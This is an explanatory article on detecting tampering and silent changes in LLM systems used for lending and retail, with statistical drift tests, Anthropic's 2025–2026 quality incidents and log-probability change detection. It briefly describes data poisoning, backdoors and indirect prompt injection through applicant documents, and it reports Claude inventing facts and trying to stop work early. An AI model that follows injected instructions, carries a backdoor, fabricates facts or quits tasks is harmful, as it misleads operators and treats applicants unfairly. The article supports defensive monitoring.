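# Detecting tampering in LLM decision systems used in finance and retail

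## How an LLM decision system works, and where it can be tampered with

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what is likely to follow. Banks, insurers and shops use LLMs to sort fraud alerts, support lending decisions, recommend products and buy on a customer's behalf. An LLM decision system uses a model's output to decide cases or advise on them. It includes the model and its instructions, documents, memory and serving software. Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to any part of that system or its data that alters its decisions.

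Operators usually see tampering as a change in a metric, such as fewer approvals, more recommendations for one brand, or a lower hit rate on fraud. The same metrics also change when the vendor updates the model, a programmer introduces a fault, or the customers change. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) survey seventeen types of attack on financial AI and note that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels and can bias decisions without triggering an immediate alarm. Small deviations can also last, because later stages act on the output automatically and feed it back in as data.

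Two invented firms serve as examples here. One is a lender whose LLM reads each personal loan application and recommends approval or refusal. Staff confirm most of its recommendations. The other is a shop whose LLM recommends products to customers who describe what they want.

### One application, layer by layer

Suppose a self-employed plumber asks the lender for $8,000 to replace her van. The recommendation depends first on the data used to train the model. A vendor trained it on a large amount of text, much of it from the public internet, and then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The lender may have fine-tuned it again on past applications marked "repaid" or "defaulted". Tampering with any of this data is called data poisoning. If an insider re-marked one broker's defaulted loans as repaid, a model fine-tuned on that archive would tend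 to favour the broker's clients. In the shop's case, someone could publish web pages or reviews written to tilt the next model towards a brand. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes this exposure to scale in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because developers scrape training text from a wide range of public sources that attackers can target. The lender can compare its own archive with a dated backup, but the vendor controls the original training data and seldom lets customers inspect it.

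Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. The form of tampering most specific to this layer is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The plumber's application contains no trigger, so she gets the recommendation that a clean model would have given. Nearly everyone else does too, which is why a backdoor can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or by altering the model directly. NIST calls direct alteration model poisoning and associates it with models that third parties train or fine-tune. A lender that uses the model through a vendor's interface never holds the weights, but one that runs an openly released model does, and can check the file against the publisher's checksum (a short fingerprint of its contents). A match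 shows only that the file has not changed since publication, and the model may already have had a backdoor by then.

When the application arrives, the lender's software puts a system prompt in front of it, a set of standing instructions that the lender writes and controls in ordinary language. One line might tell the model to recommend refusal if repayments would exceed 40% of monthly income. An employee who changes 40 to 35 without authority has tampered with the prompt, even though the credit committee could vote for the same edit as a matter of policy. The model's outputs would be identical in both cases, so only the record of who approved the edit can show whether it was tampering.

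The software then retrieves relevant documents and adds them to the input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For the plumber, these might be the policy page on self-employed applicants, three bank statements and a letter from her accountant. Someone who swapped the policy page for a stricter one would change her result without altering the model. Prompt injection could also change it. This is text in the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. NIST attributes the weakness to the design of LLMs, which receive data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw similar to the one behind decades-old attacks on databases. The injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it is in an outside source the system reads, such as the accountant's letter or, at the shop, a seller's product description. The lender owns the document store,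 but applicants and other outsiders write much of what goes into it, so neither the operator nor the vendor fully controls this layer.

Such injections are a common worry, but how often they happen is less clear. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first on its list of LLM risks in August 2026, as it had in the two previous editions. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded incidents.

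Some systems also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier sessions and adds them to later inputs. If the plumber asked about a loan in the spring, the lender's system may have stored "income verified". A planted or altered note affects every later decision about that customer but no one else, so it is almost invisible in an average over thousands of cases. The memory may be stored in the operator's own database or in a feature that the vendor runs, and this arrangement limits how much of it the operator can inspect.

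The last layer is the serving software, which assembles the input, runs the model, sets options such as how randomly the model chooses words, and converts the answer into a decision. If the model's output for the plumber is "approve, subject to a guarantor", the code has to treat that as either an approval or a refusal. Someone could tamper with this layer by changing such a rule or by redirecting some requests to a different model. A bug can have the same effect. The vendor normally runs the servers that hold the model, while the lender runs the application code around them.

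Because of this division of labour, the lender has to check the vendor's layers mostly through their outputs, whereas it can compare its own prompt, documents and code line by line with last month's versions.

### What shows on the outside

The symptoms fall into three types. Output drift is a change over time in the distribution of a system's outputs, whatever the cause, such as a fall in the lender's approval rate from 62% in one period to 55% in the next. A new bias is a difference in how the system treats groups of cases that was not there before and that the merits of the cases do not explain. For example, applicants from one region may begin to fare worse than applicants elsewhere with the same finances, or the shop's system may start to prefer one brand of kettle over others of equal price and quality. An unexplained change in accuracy is a rise or fall in the share of correct answers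 that no known change accounts for. A rise counts because correct answers may have leaked into the inputs.

Opposite changes in two groups can cancel out in the total. If approvals rise in the north as they fall in the south, the overall approval rate can stay at 62%. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in conventional credit scoring, where two applicant characteristics can shift in opposite directions and leave the average predicted risk unchanged. An analyst who watches only the average then wrongly concludes that nothing has changed. The remedy is to check slices, which are defined subsets such as one region, merchant or product type, as well as the whole.

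### When the cases change and the system does not

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it now receives. X is the input, such as a loan application or a customer's request, and Y is the correct answer, such as whether the loan will default or which product suits the customer. P(X) is the mix of inputs, P(Y) is the mix of correct answers, and P(Y|X) is the chance that each answer is correct for a given input.

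| Type | What changes | Lending | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), while P(Y\|X) stays the same | An advertising campaign brings in younger applicants, who repay as often as similar applicants did before | In December more customers ask for gifts under $30; what suits such a request is the same as in June |
| Label shift | P(Y), while the inputs belonging to each answer look as before | The share of applicants who will default rises from 4% to 6%, but defaulters' applications look as they always did | A cold autumn raises the share of customers who need a heater; they describe what they want in the usual words |
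| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) | Interest rates rise, and applicants with the same income and debts default more often | A phone maker ends software support for a model, which is no longer a good answer to "a phone that will last five years" |

Real episodes mix these types, and some do not look like a change in people. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in the last two months as a sign of risk. A new credit provider enters the market and runs a check on everybody for marketing purposes. The extra enquiry makes every applicant look riskier, although their actual risk has not changed.

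The table leaves out the quantity that matters for detecting tampering, which is the distribution of the system's own recommendations for a given input. None of the three shifts alters this distribution, so a system that nobody has touched should keep giving the same spread of answers to the same application, whatever happens to the economy. A vendor update, a bug or an altered system prompt can change that spread, so the most informative check is often to run stored cases through the system again, which engineers call replay. Because LLM outputs usually vary from run to run, a single different answer proves little, and the operator has to repeat each case. Replaying old cases also misses an instruction injected through a new applicant's letter, because the instruction is part of the input and last year's applications do not contain it.

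### Why the correct answers arrive late

A lender can check whether its system has gone wrong by seeing who repays, but this is slow. Banks usually count a customer as in default after three missed payments in a twelve-month cycle. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100 new customers whose average predicted risk is 5%. The bank expects five defaults, but it can compare that with the true count only when the twelve months are over. If someone tampered with the lender's system in June, the lender would not have the full repayment results until the following June.

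Shops find out sooner than lenders whether a decision was right. A fraudulent order shows up as a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it. This commonly takes weeks, because the cardholder has to notice the charge first. When a lender wrongly refuses an applicant, there is no loan to repay, so no repayment record ever reveals the mistake. Tampering that causes unjust refusals therefore does not show up in the default figures.

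In the meantime, operators have two substitutes. They can compare the system's answers with those in a reference set, which contains stored cases with trusted correct answers and is kept out of training. They can also monitor inputs and outputs for changes, which doesn't require correct answers but does require a rule for deciding when a change is large enough to act on.

### Sixty-two per cent to fifty-five

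A two-sample test is such a rule. It compares samples from two periods and computes a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system had not changed. A p-value of 0.03 means that an unchanged system would show such a gap in 3% of comparisons. It does not mean there is a 3% chance that the system is unchanged, and it does not indicate what caused the gap.

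Let the lender make 10,000 decisions in each period. Over both periods together it approved 58.5%. If that had been the true rate all along, the difference between the two periods would have a standard error (its typical size by chance) of

√(0.585 × 0.415 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 0.0070,

or 0.7 percentage points. The actual fall is 7 points, which is ten standard errors, and the p-value is below one in a billion billion. This calculation treats the decisions as independent, which they may not be, for instance if one broker sends in hundreds of similar applications. But even if such clustering cut the useful sample to a tenth, the fall would still be more than three standard errors.

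Many banks would look at a different number first. The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of cases in each category now, pᵢ, with the share in a reference period, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Each term is zero when a share has not moved and positive when it has moved in either direction. For the lender there are two categories:

- approvals: (0.55 − 0.62) × ln(0.55/0.62) ≈ 0.0084
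- refusals: (0.45 − 0.38) × ln(0.45/0.38) ≈ 0.0118

The index totals 0.020. By convention, a value under 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 needs a closer look, and a value above 0.25 indicates a material change. The dashboard therefore shows no alert, even though 700 more applicants in every 10,000 are denied loans. Approvals would have to fall to about 46% before the index reached 0.10.

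The two results are consistent because the PSI measures the size of a change regardless of the number of cases, while the test measures how hard the change is to explain by chance. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the customary PSI thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis, who offered them as examples and did not tie them to sample size or to any particular amount of shift. When nothing has changed and the reference shares are fixed, the PSI multiplied by the number of cases follows, in large samples, a chi-square distribution, which is a standard way to describe random variation in counts. The lender's reference shares are not fixed, because they come from a sample of 10,000, and this halves the multiplier to 5,000. The result is 5,000 × 0.0202 = 101. With two categories, the square root of this figure is the number of standard errors, which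 is again about ten. By the same calculation, a PSI of 0.0008 would already be significant at the usual 5% level.

Fixed thresholds are also unreliable in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a moderate shift across ten equally common categories. The measured shift exceeded the 0.25 threshold in 55% of samples of 50 cases but in only 0.03% of samples of 500, so larger samples made an alarm less likely. With no shift, samples of 50 cases exceeded the threshold 24% of the time. This is the false alarm rate, the share of fault-free periods that a test flags.

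Replacing the PSI with significance tests would be a mistake, because with enough data a test flags changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%, and the p-value is 0.15%. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A lender that tests forty slices a week at the 5% level can expect two every week with nothing wrong. Potgieter and colleagues propose that the bank first state how large a shift in any category it can tolerate, and then test whether the true shift exceeds that. This order seems right. If the lender had decided beforehand to investigate any move of more than three points in its approval rate, a fall of seven points on 10,000 decisions would have triggered an investigation, and a fall of half a point would not.

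Another problem with the PSI is that it becomes infinite if the shop's system starts recommending a brand it never recommended before, because that brand's reference share is zero. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares the PSI with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays usable in such cases because it can never exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), but is less sensitive to real shifts.

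Inputs to an LLM pose a more basic problem, because a customer's request is text and does not come in categories. The usual solution is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another, and to compare the embeddings from the two periods. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes several such measures, including MAUVE, which divides the space of embeddings into regions and compares how each period's texts are distributed among them. The regions take the place of the bank's categories. The paper favours embeddings from the LLM itself, because a separate model may represent the text differently, but a lender that rents its LLM often has no access to that model's embeddings.

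### What practitioners say they lack

In March 2026 NIST published a survey of how organisations watch AI systems in use, under the number AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops in the spring of 2025 and a review of 87 papers, and sorted monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
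- operational: whether the infrastructure gives consistent service
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to the people who use it and of high quality
- security: whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

Tampering belongs under security, but the lender's falling approval rate would appear under functionality, and the logs that could explain it come under operations. In a large bank, three separate departments may well handle these areas.

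The workshop participants' complaints closely match the lender's difficulties. They lacked agreed baselines and thresholds for when a deviation should trigger a review. They also lacked good sets of correct answers, which one paper in the review describes as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". They found it hard to detect drift and asked how to tell whether a model has gone stale. Several did not know who should do the monitoring or what to do after finding an anomaly. Rao and colleagues worked from notes, not recordings, and did not measure how common each problem is. The document sets no thresholds of its own.

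Two of the gaps make it harder to find a cause. First, logs are often scattered across machines and suppliers. Unless the lender has stored which system prompt, documents and model version produced each decision, it cannot reconstruct why the plumber was refused one month when she would have been approved the month before. Second, the lender has a limited view of the vendor's layers. Participants described the strain of keeping up with rapid vendor releases, any of which can change the lender's decisions even when the lender has edited nothing.

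## Anthropic's quality incidents of 2025 and 2026

Vendors can also miss the effects of their own changes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of LLMs, twice spent weeks looking for the cause of complaints that Claude had got worse, first in August and September 2025 and again in March and April 2026. Each time it found three separate faults of its own making and reported no attacker. Outsiders cannot check these explanations against Anthropic's servers, and the second episode centred on coding products rather than lending or retail systems. Still, the two accounts describe in unusual detail how a decline looks before anyone knows the cause.

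### Three bugs in the serving software

Customers reach Claude through Anthropic's API or through two cloud services that resell it, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The model runs on three makes of chip, so one model name covers several installations that should all give equally good answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how these installations stopped giving equally good answers.

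On 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. The share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some customers got a long run of bad answers while others got none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

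The second bug came from a misconfiguration on 25 August. An LLM chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of probabilities, and the bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Answers to English questions could contain Thai characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, but only on Anthropic's own API.

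The third bug arose because different parts of the software calculated probabilities at different precision and could produce different results for which token was most likely, so the best candidate was sometimes dropped from the list. Engineers had patched one form of this in December 2024. In late August 2025 they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the patch, which had been masking a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. Switching on debugging tools also changed its behaviour. Anthropic confirmed the bug on the small model Haiku 3.5, found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it, and never managed to reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

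By the end of August, customers using the same model could have quite different experiences, and some could have no problems at all. Taken together, the complaints looked like random decline with no single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not at first connect the increase with the load-balancing change, which seemed ordinary. The misrouting had begun more than three weeks earlier.

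### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some outputs by hand, and releases changes to a small group first. It gives several reasons why these safeguards failed. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a test. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance about as much as the decline they are meant to detect.

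Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that part of this noise comes from the way people compare scores. Take a test of 1,000 questions on which a model scores about 50%, and suppose that its score falls by three percentage points after a software change. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, their difference would have a standard error of

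√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points, and a three-point fall could easily be chance. But both versions answered the same questions. Say that 65 answers went from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, while the other 900 stayed as they were. If the model had not got worse, the 100 changed answers should split about evenly, and a split of 65 to 35 or worse has a probability of roughly 0.2%. The data are the same, but the comparison question by question finds the decline and the comparison of totals misses it. On larger sets of questions, Kübler and colleagues could attribute a drop of 0.3% to a real decline.

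Better statistics would not have caught the first bug in its early weeks. It sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, so a 1,000-question test run through the live service would have reached a wrong server about eight times. Even if all eight answers had been wrong as a result, the drop would not have stood out from normal variation. The same model can answer differently depending on the chip it runs on or the other requests processed alongside. If 100 answers change for such harmless reasons, the number of correct answers typically rises or falls by about ten. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous evaluations on its production systems.

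Operators who host their own models have the same problem. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running LLMs. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked fine but scored worse on standard tests. The largest group of causes, at 30.6%, was in the serving program's own logic. Such counts are probably too low. *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out that a silent failure returns a success code and passes every health check, so nobody investigates and few people report it.

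### Three product changes in Claude Code

The second episode began with deliberate decisions. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic made the first on 4 March 2026, when it lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort" from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. At high effort, it sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much less waiting. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

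On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to save work when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had acted as it did, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The deletions also stopped the software from reusing text it had already processed and cached. This probably used up customers' allowances faster, which led to complaints that seemed unrelated to Claude's behaviour.

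The bug got through human and automated code review, several layers of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and the engineers took over a week to confirm the cause before they fixed the bug on 10 April. The engineers described old sessions as a corner case, but the developer Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted eleven such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

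The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt to write at most 25 words between actions and, unless the task needed more, at most 100 in the final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic does not state how many questions that evaluation contained, or whether 3% means percentage points.

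Based on these dates, only the first two changes were live at the same time, for twelve days. The third went live six days after Anthropic fixed the second, so a customer could have seen the product recover and then decline again. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic describes the combined effect as "broad, inconsistent degradation", similar to how it described the effect the year before.

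### Complaints and logs as evidence

In both episodes, customers noticed problems before the company's tests detected them, but complaints are still a poor measure of quality. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, considered the 2025 case notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that talk of declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after the release of Claude 4.1. It links the rise to a bug Anthropic acknowledged, but new weekly usage limits were also angering customers in the same period.

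Some users measured changes in Claude Code's behavior. According to VentureBeat, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, filed an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files on 2 April 2026. The GitHub user benvanik posted a version of it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The logs cover 30 January to 1 April. Claude read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February, but only 2.0 after 8 March. The estimated length of its reasoning had already fallen by 67% in late February.

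InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes these symptoms as closely matching Anthropic's three causes. The dates don't support this well. The decline in the logs starts in mid-February, more than two weeks before the first cause. The logs end before the length limit was introduced, and they overlap with the caching bug by only a week. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts as bcherny, suggested another possible cause. From 9 February, the new Opus 4.6 adjusted its own reasoning length. He also argued that a change in what the product displayed may have distorted the analysis. In a separate reply, Cherny told a user that Claude had invented facts in turns with no reasoning, although the effort setting was high. Anthropic's postmortem does not list this as a cause, so its account may well be incomplete.

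The logs also have weaknesses. Claude wrote the analysis, and the user's work changed between the two periods. In February the user ran one to three sessions at once, and in early March five to ten or more across ten projects. Based on the published percentages, the early period contains about 1,200 edits and the later one about 15,000. The later tasks may have needed less reading, which would be a distribution shift rather than a worse model. The count of phrases with which Claude tried to stop work early rose from zero to 173, but the user built the phrase detector in response to that behaviour, so any earlier instances may not have been counted.

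Other outside measurements were worse. A widely shared benchmark result showed Opus 4.6 falling from 83.3% to 68.3%, but VentureBeat reports that the first run used six tasks and the second thirty. On the tasks common to both, the score fell by about two points. At the other extreme, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec claimed a 47% drop in code quality. Nolan also reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong. Many customers suspected Anthropic of saving computing power, which it denies.

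### From the lender's side

Suppose the lender had used Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API for 10,000 decisions a month in August 2025. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about 80 applications would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all of them had changed from approvals to refusals, the approval rate would have fallen by 0.8 percentage points, hardly more than the standard error of 0.7 points for a comparison between two such months. In the worst hour, the lender would have handled about 14 applications, two of them misrouted. If it had used Bedrock instead, at most 18 applications would have been affected in a month.

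Complaints would have helped less than they did with programmers, who read the output and know when it is wrong. A refused applicant doesn't know that another server would have approved her. The shop would find the second bug more easily, because customers would notice Thai characters in a product recommendation.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported the Sonnet 4 fault on 9 September, five weeks after it began on 5 August, and the full explanation followed on 17 September. Anthropic was quicker in November 2025, when it fixed and announced a fault in Haiku 4.5 within about a day, according to a copy of the notice kept by IsDown (2025).

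Anthropic states that the 2026 episode did not affect the API, so a lender that called the API directly would have seen no change. A shop whose assistant ran on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building such assistants, could have been affected. The shop could have compared the date its problems began with the dated releases in Anthropic's *Changelog*, although one commenter quoted by InfoQ complained that Anthropic did not tell users when it changed the system prompt.

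All six faults started or were released on a particular day, so an abrupt start would not have pointed to an attacker. More specific observations would have helped:

| Fault | What an operator exposed to it could have observed |
|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Bad answers cluster in particular conversations, and their share differs between the API and Bedrock |
| Corrupted output | Stray foreign characters appear on the API but not on Bedrock or Vertex AI |
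| Faulty token selection | The same stored case succeeds on one run and fails on the next |
| Lower reasoning effort | Setting the effort back to high restores the answers |
| Deleted reasoning | Only sessions resumed after an hour's pause go wrong |
| Length limit | Removing one prompt line restores the answers |

The first three patterns depend on the vendor's infrastructure, not on the applicant or product. Tampering for profit should instead produce errors that favour one broker or brand, whichever server handles the request. If the lender replayed the same cases, with the same prompt and documents, through both the API and Bedrock, a swapped policy page would distort both sets of answers, while corrupted output would appear in only one. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a saboteur might want only random errors, and a fault that affects long inputs could mainly affect self-employed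 applicants, who send more paperwork.

The last three rows show the cause but not the motive. Anthropic's staff were authorized to change the effort setting and the prompt. As with the lender's 40% rule, only the change records could distinguish these edits from identical unauthorized ones.

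## Tracking log-probabilities to detect a changed model

Since the lender sees only the outputs of its vendor's model, it can look for unannounced changes by repeatedly sending the model the same list of prompts, called a fixed prompt set, and comparing the answers. As with replay, a change in the applicants or the economy cannot explain a difference in the output.

Chance still can, but comparing the model's probabilities for each word instead of the words themselves removes most of this noise.

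### What a log-probability is

Before an LLM writes a token, it calculates a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. When T is near zero, the token with the highest score gets almost all the probability. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability at T = 1, so a probability of 50% becomes −0.69 and a probability of 1% becomes −4.6. Some vendors return the log-probabilities of the five to twenty most likely tokens along with the text.

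Identical requests to an unchanged model can return slightly different log-probabilities, because the chip and the other requests processed at the same time slightly affect the arithmetic. Comparing one request from before a suspected change with one from after therefore can't reliably show whether the model changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that each token's log-probability fluctuated around a steady average. Their method tests whether these averages have changed.

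### The test step by step

1. Send "x", request one token of output with its log-probabilities, and repeat this the same number of times in each of two periods.
2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest log-probability in that reply, since its true value cannot be higher.
3. Average each token's log-probabilities within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result S.
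5. Pool the replies, shuffle them at random into two groups of the original size, and recalculate S. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave an S at least as large as the real one.

The shuffling works because, if nothing has changed, it makes no difference which period a reply came from. Statisticians call this a permutation test. Here is an example with invented numbers, four replies per period and only two tokens:

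| Token | Log-probabilities in March | Average | Log-probabilities in April | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.51 | −0.505 | −0.58, −0.60, −0.57, −0.59 | −0.585 |
| "The" | −1.60, −1.57, −1.62, −1.61 | −1.600 | −1.45, −1.42, −1.47, −1.46 | −1.450 |

The averages differ by 0.08 and 0.15, so S is 0.115. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give an S of 0.115, because any other division mixes March values with April values and brings the averages closer together. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029, which is significant at the 5% level.

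The probability of "Hello" has fallen from 60% to 56%. If the vendor had returned only words, the lender would have needed roughly 900 answers from each period for a gap of that size to equal two standard errors.

### How small a change it can find

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned some versions on as few as one example, deleted a fraction of the weights in others, and added random noise to the remaining versions. They scored each detection method by its AUC, the probability that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

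Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 0.670 for the best-known method based on the text of longer answers. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so the advantage over the algebra questions is not certain. The difference in cost is much clearer. At GPT-4.1's prices, running log-probability tracking once an hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer answers.

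Log-probability tracking also detected much smaller changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions required the removal of one in sixteen. It usually detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. A single-letter prompt unrelated to the training example is enough because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights slightly.

The exception was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone. In one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step, and every method had trouble detecting such changes. An attacker could also use LoRA to try to avoid detection.

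The altered versions included no backdoors. If someone planted a backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning, the log-probabilities should change even though "x" does not contain the trigger. But a backdoor present before the lender's first measurement is part of the baseline, so it causes no alarm.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves one model. They sent "x" to each endpoint once an hour.

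Hourly tests at the 5% level would give about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint, so the researchers used a stricter rule. They compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least twelve standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The invented shift of 0.115 would have been too small to report, so the survey probably missed many small changes.

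It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be the most stable. Nineteen OpenAI endpoints showed none. The researchers had asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, but xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The true number of changes and the share of correct alarms are therefore unknown.

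A fault that affects only some requests is harder to find. Anthropic's early misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, so a monitor sending one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. One odd reply among a day's 24 may not move the average enough to trigger an alarm.

### When the vendor returns only text

Many vendors do not offer log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than sixty providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. Access can also become more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API.

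An operator who receives only text can use the older method that scored 0.670. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) was the first to frame the problem as a test of whether two samples of answers come from the same distribution, and log-probability tracking later adopted this framing. One sample, the reference, can come from the publisher's weights or from the same endpoint at an earlier date.

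Their test compares two answers to the same prompt position by position and counts the places where both have the same token. It then calculates

(average matches within sample 1) + (average matches within sample 2) − 2 × (average matches between the samples)

Suppose that answers of 50 tokens match in 12 places on average within each sample but in only 9 places between the samples. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It would be close to zero if both samples came from the same model. Shuffling the answers again gives a p-value.

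With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical change in about three-quarters of attempts. These changes included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. They were larger than most of the changes in the later comparison, which helps explain the lower score there. Gao and colleagues also found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models differed from the weights Meta released. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so monthly audits would cost a lender under $12 a year.

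A pass is weaker evidence than an alarm. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. It cautions that a pass does not certify that the service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers in the sample.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes from a model's text output using fewer tokens. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens. At a temperature of zero the model should always choose the likelier token, but when the two are this close, small fluctuations in the arithmetic determine which one it chooses, so both appear over repeated queries. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and then only one of them appears.

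To find border inputs, an operator sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The operator then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. For each later check, the operator collects three new answers per prompt and compares them with the reference.

The method averages over prompts because three answers to one prompt would be too few. If two tokens are exactly tied, the chance that all three answers are the same is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, even when the model has not changed. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

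In controlled tests, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year. Model equality testing at temperature zero reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how much they spent on the search. The method failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning and therefore its first token.

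Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and reported eight changes, counting only those that lasted at least four days. The public changelog of Together AI, a provider, confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model.

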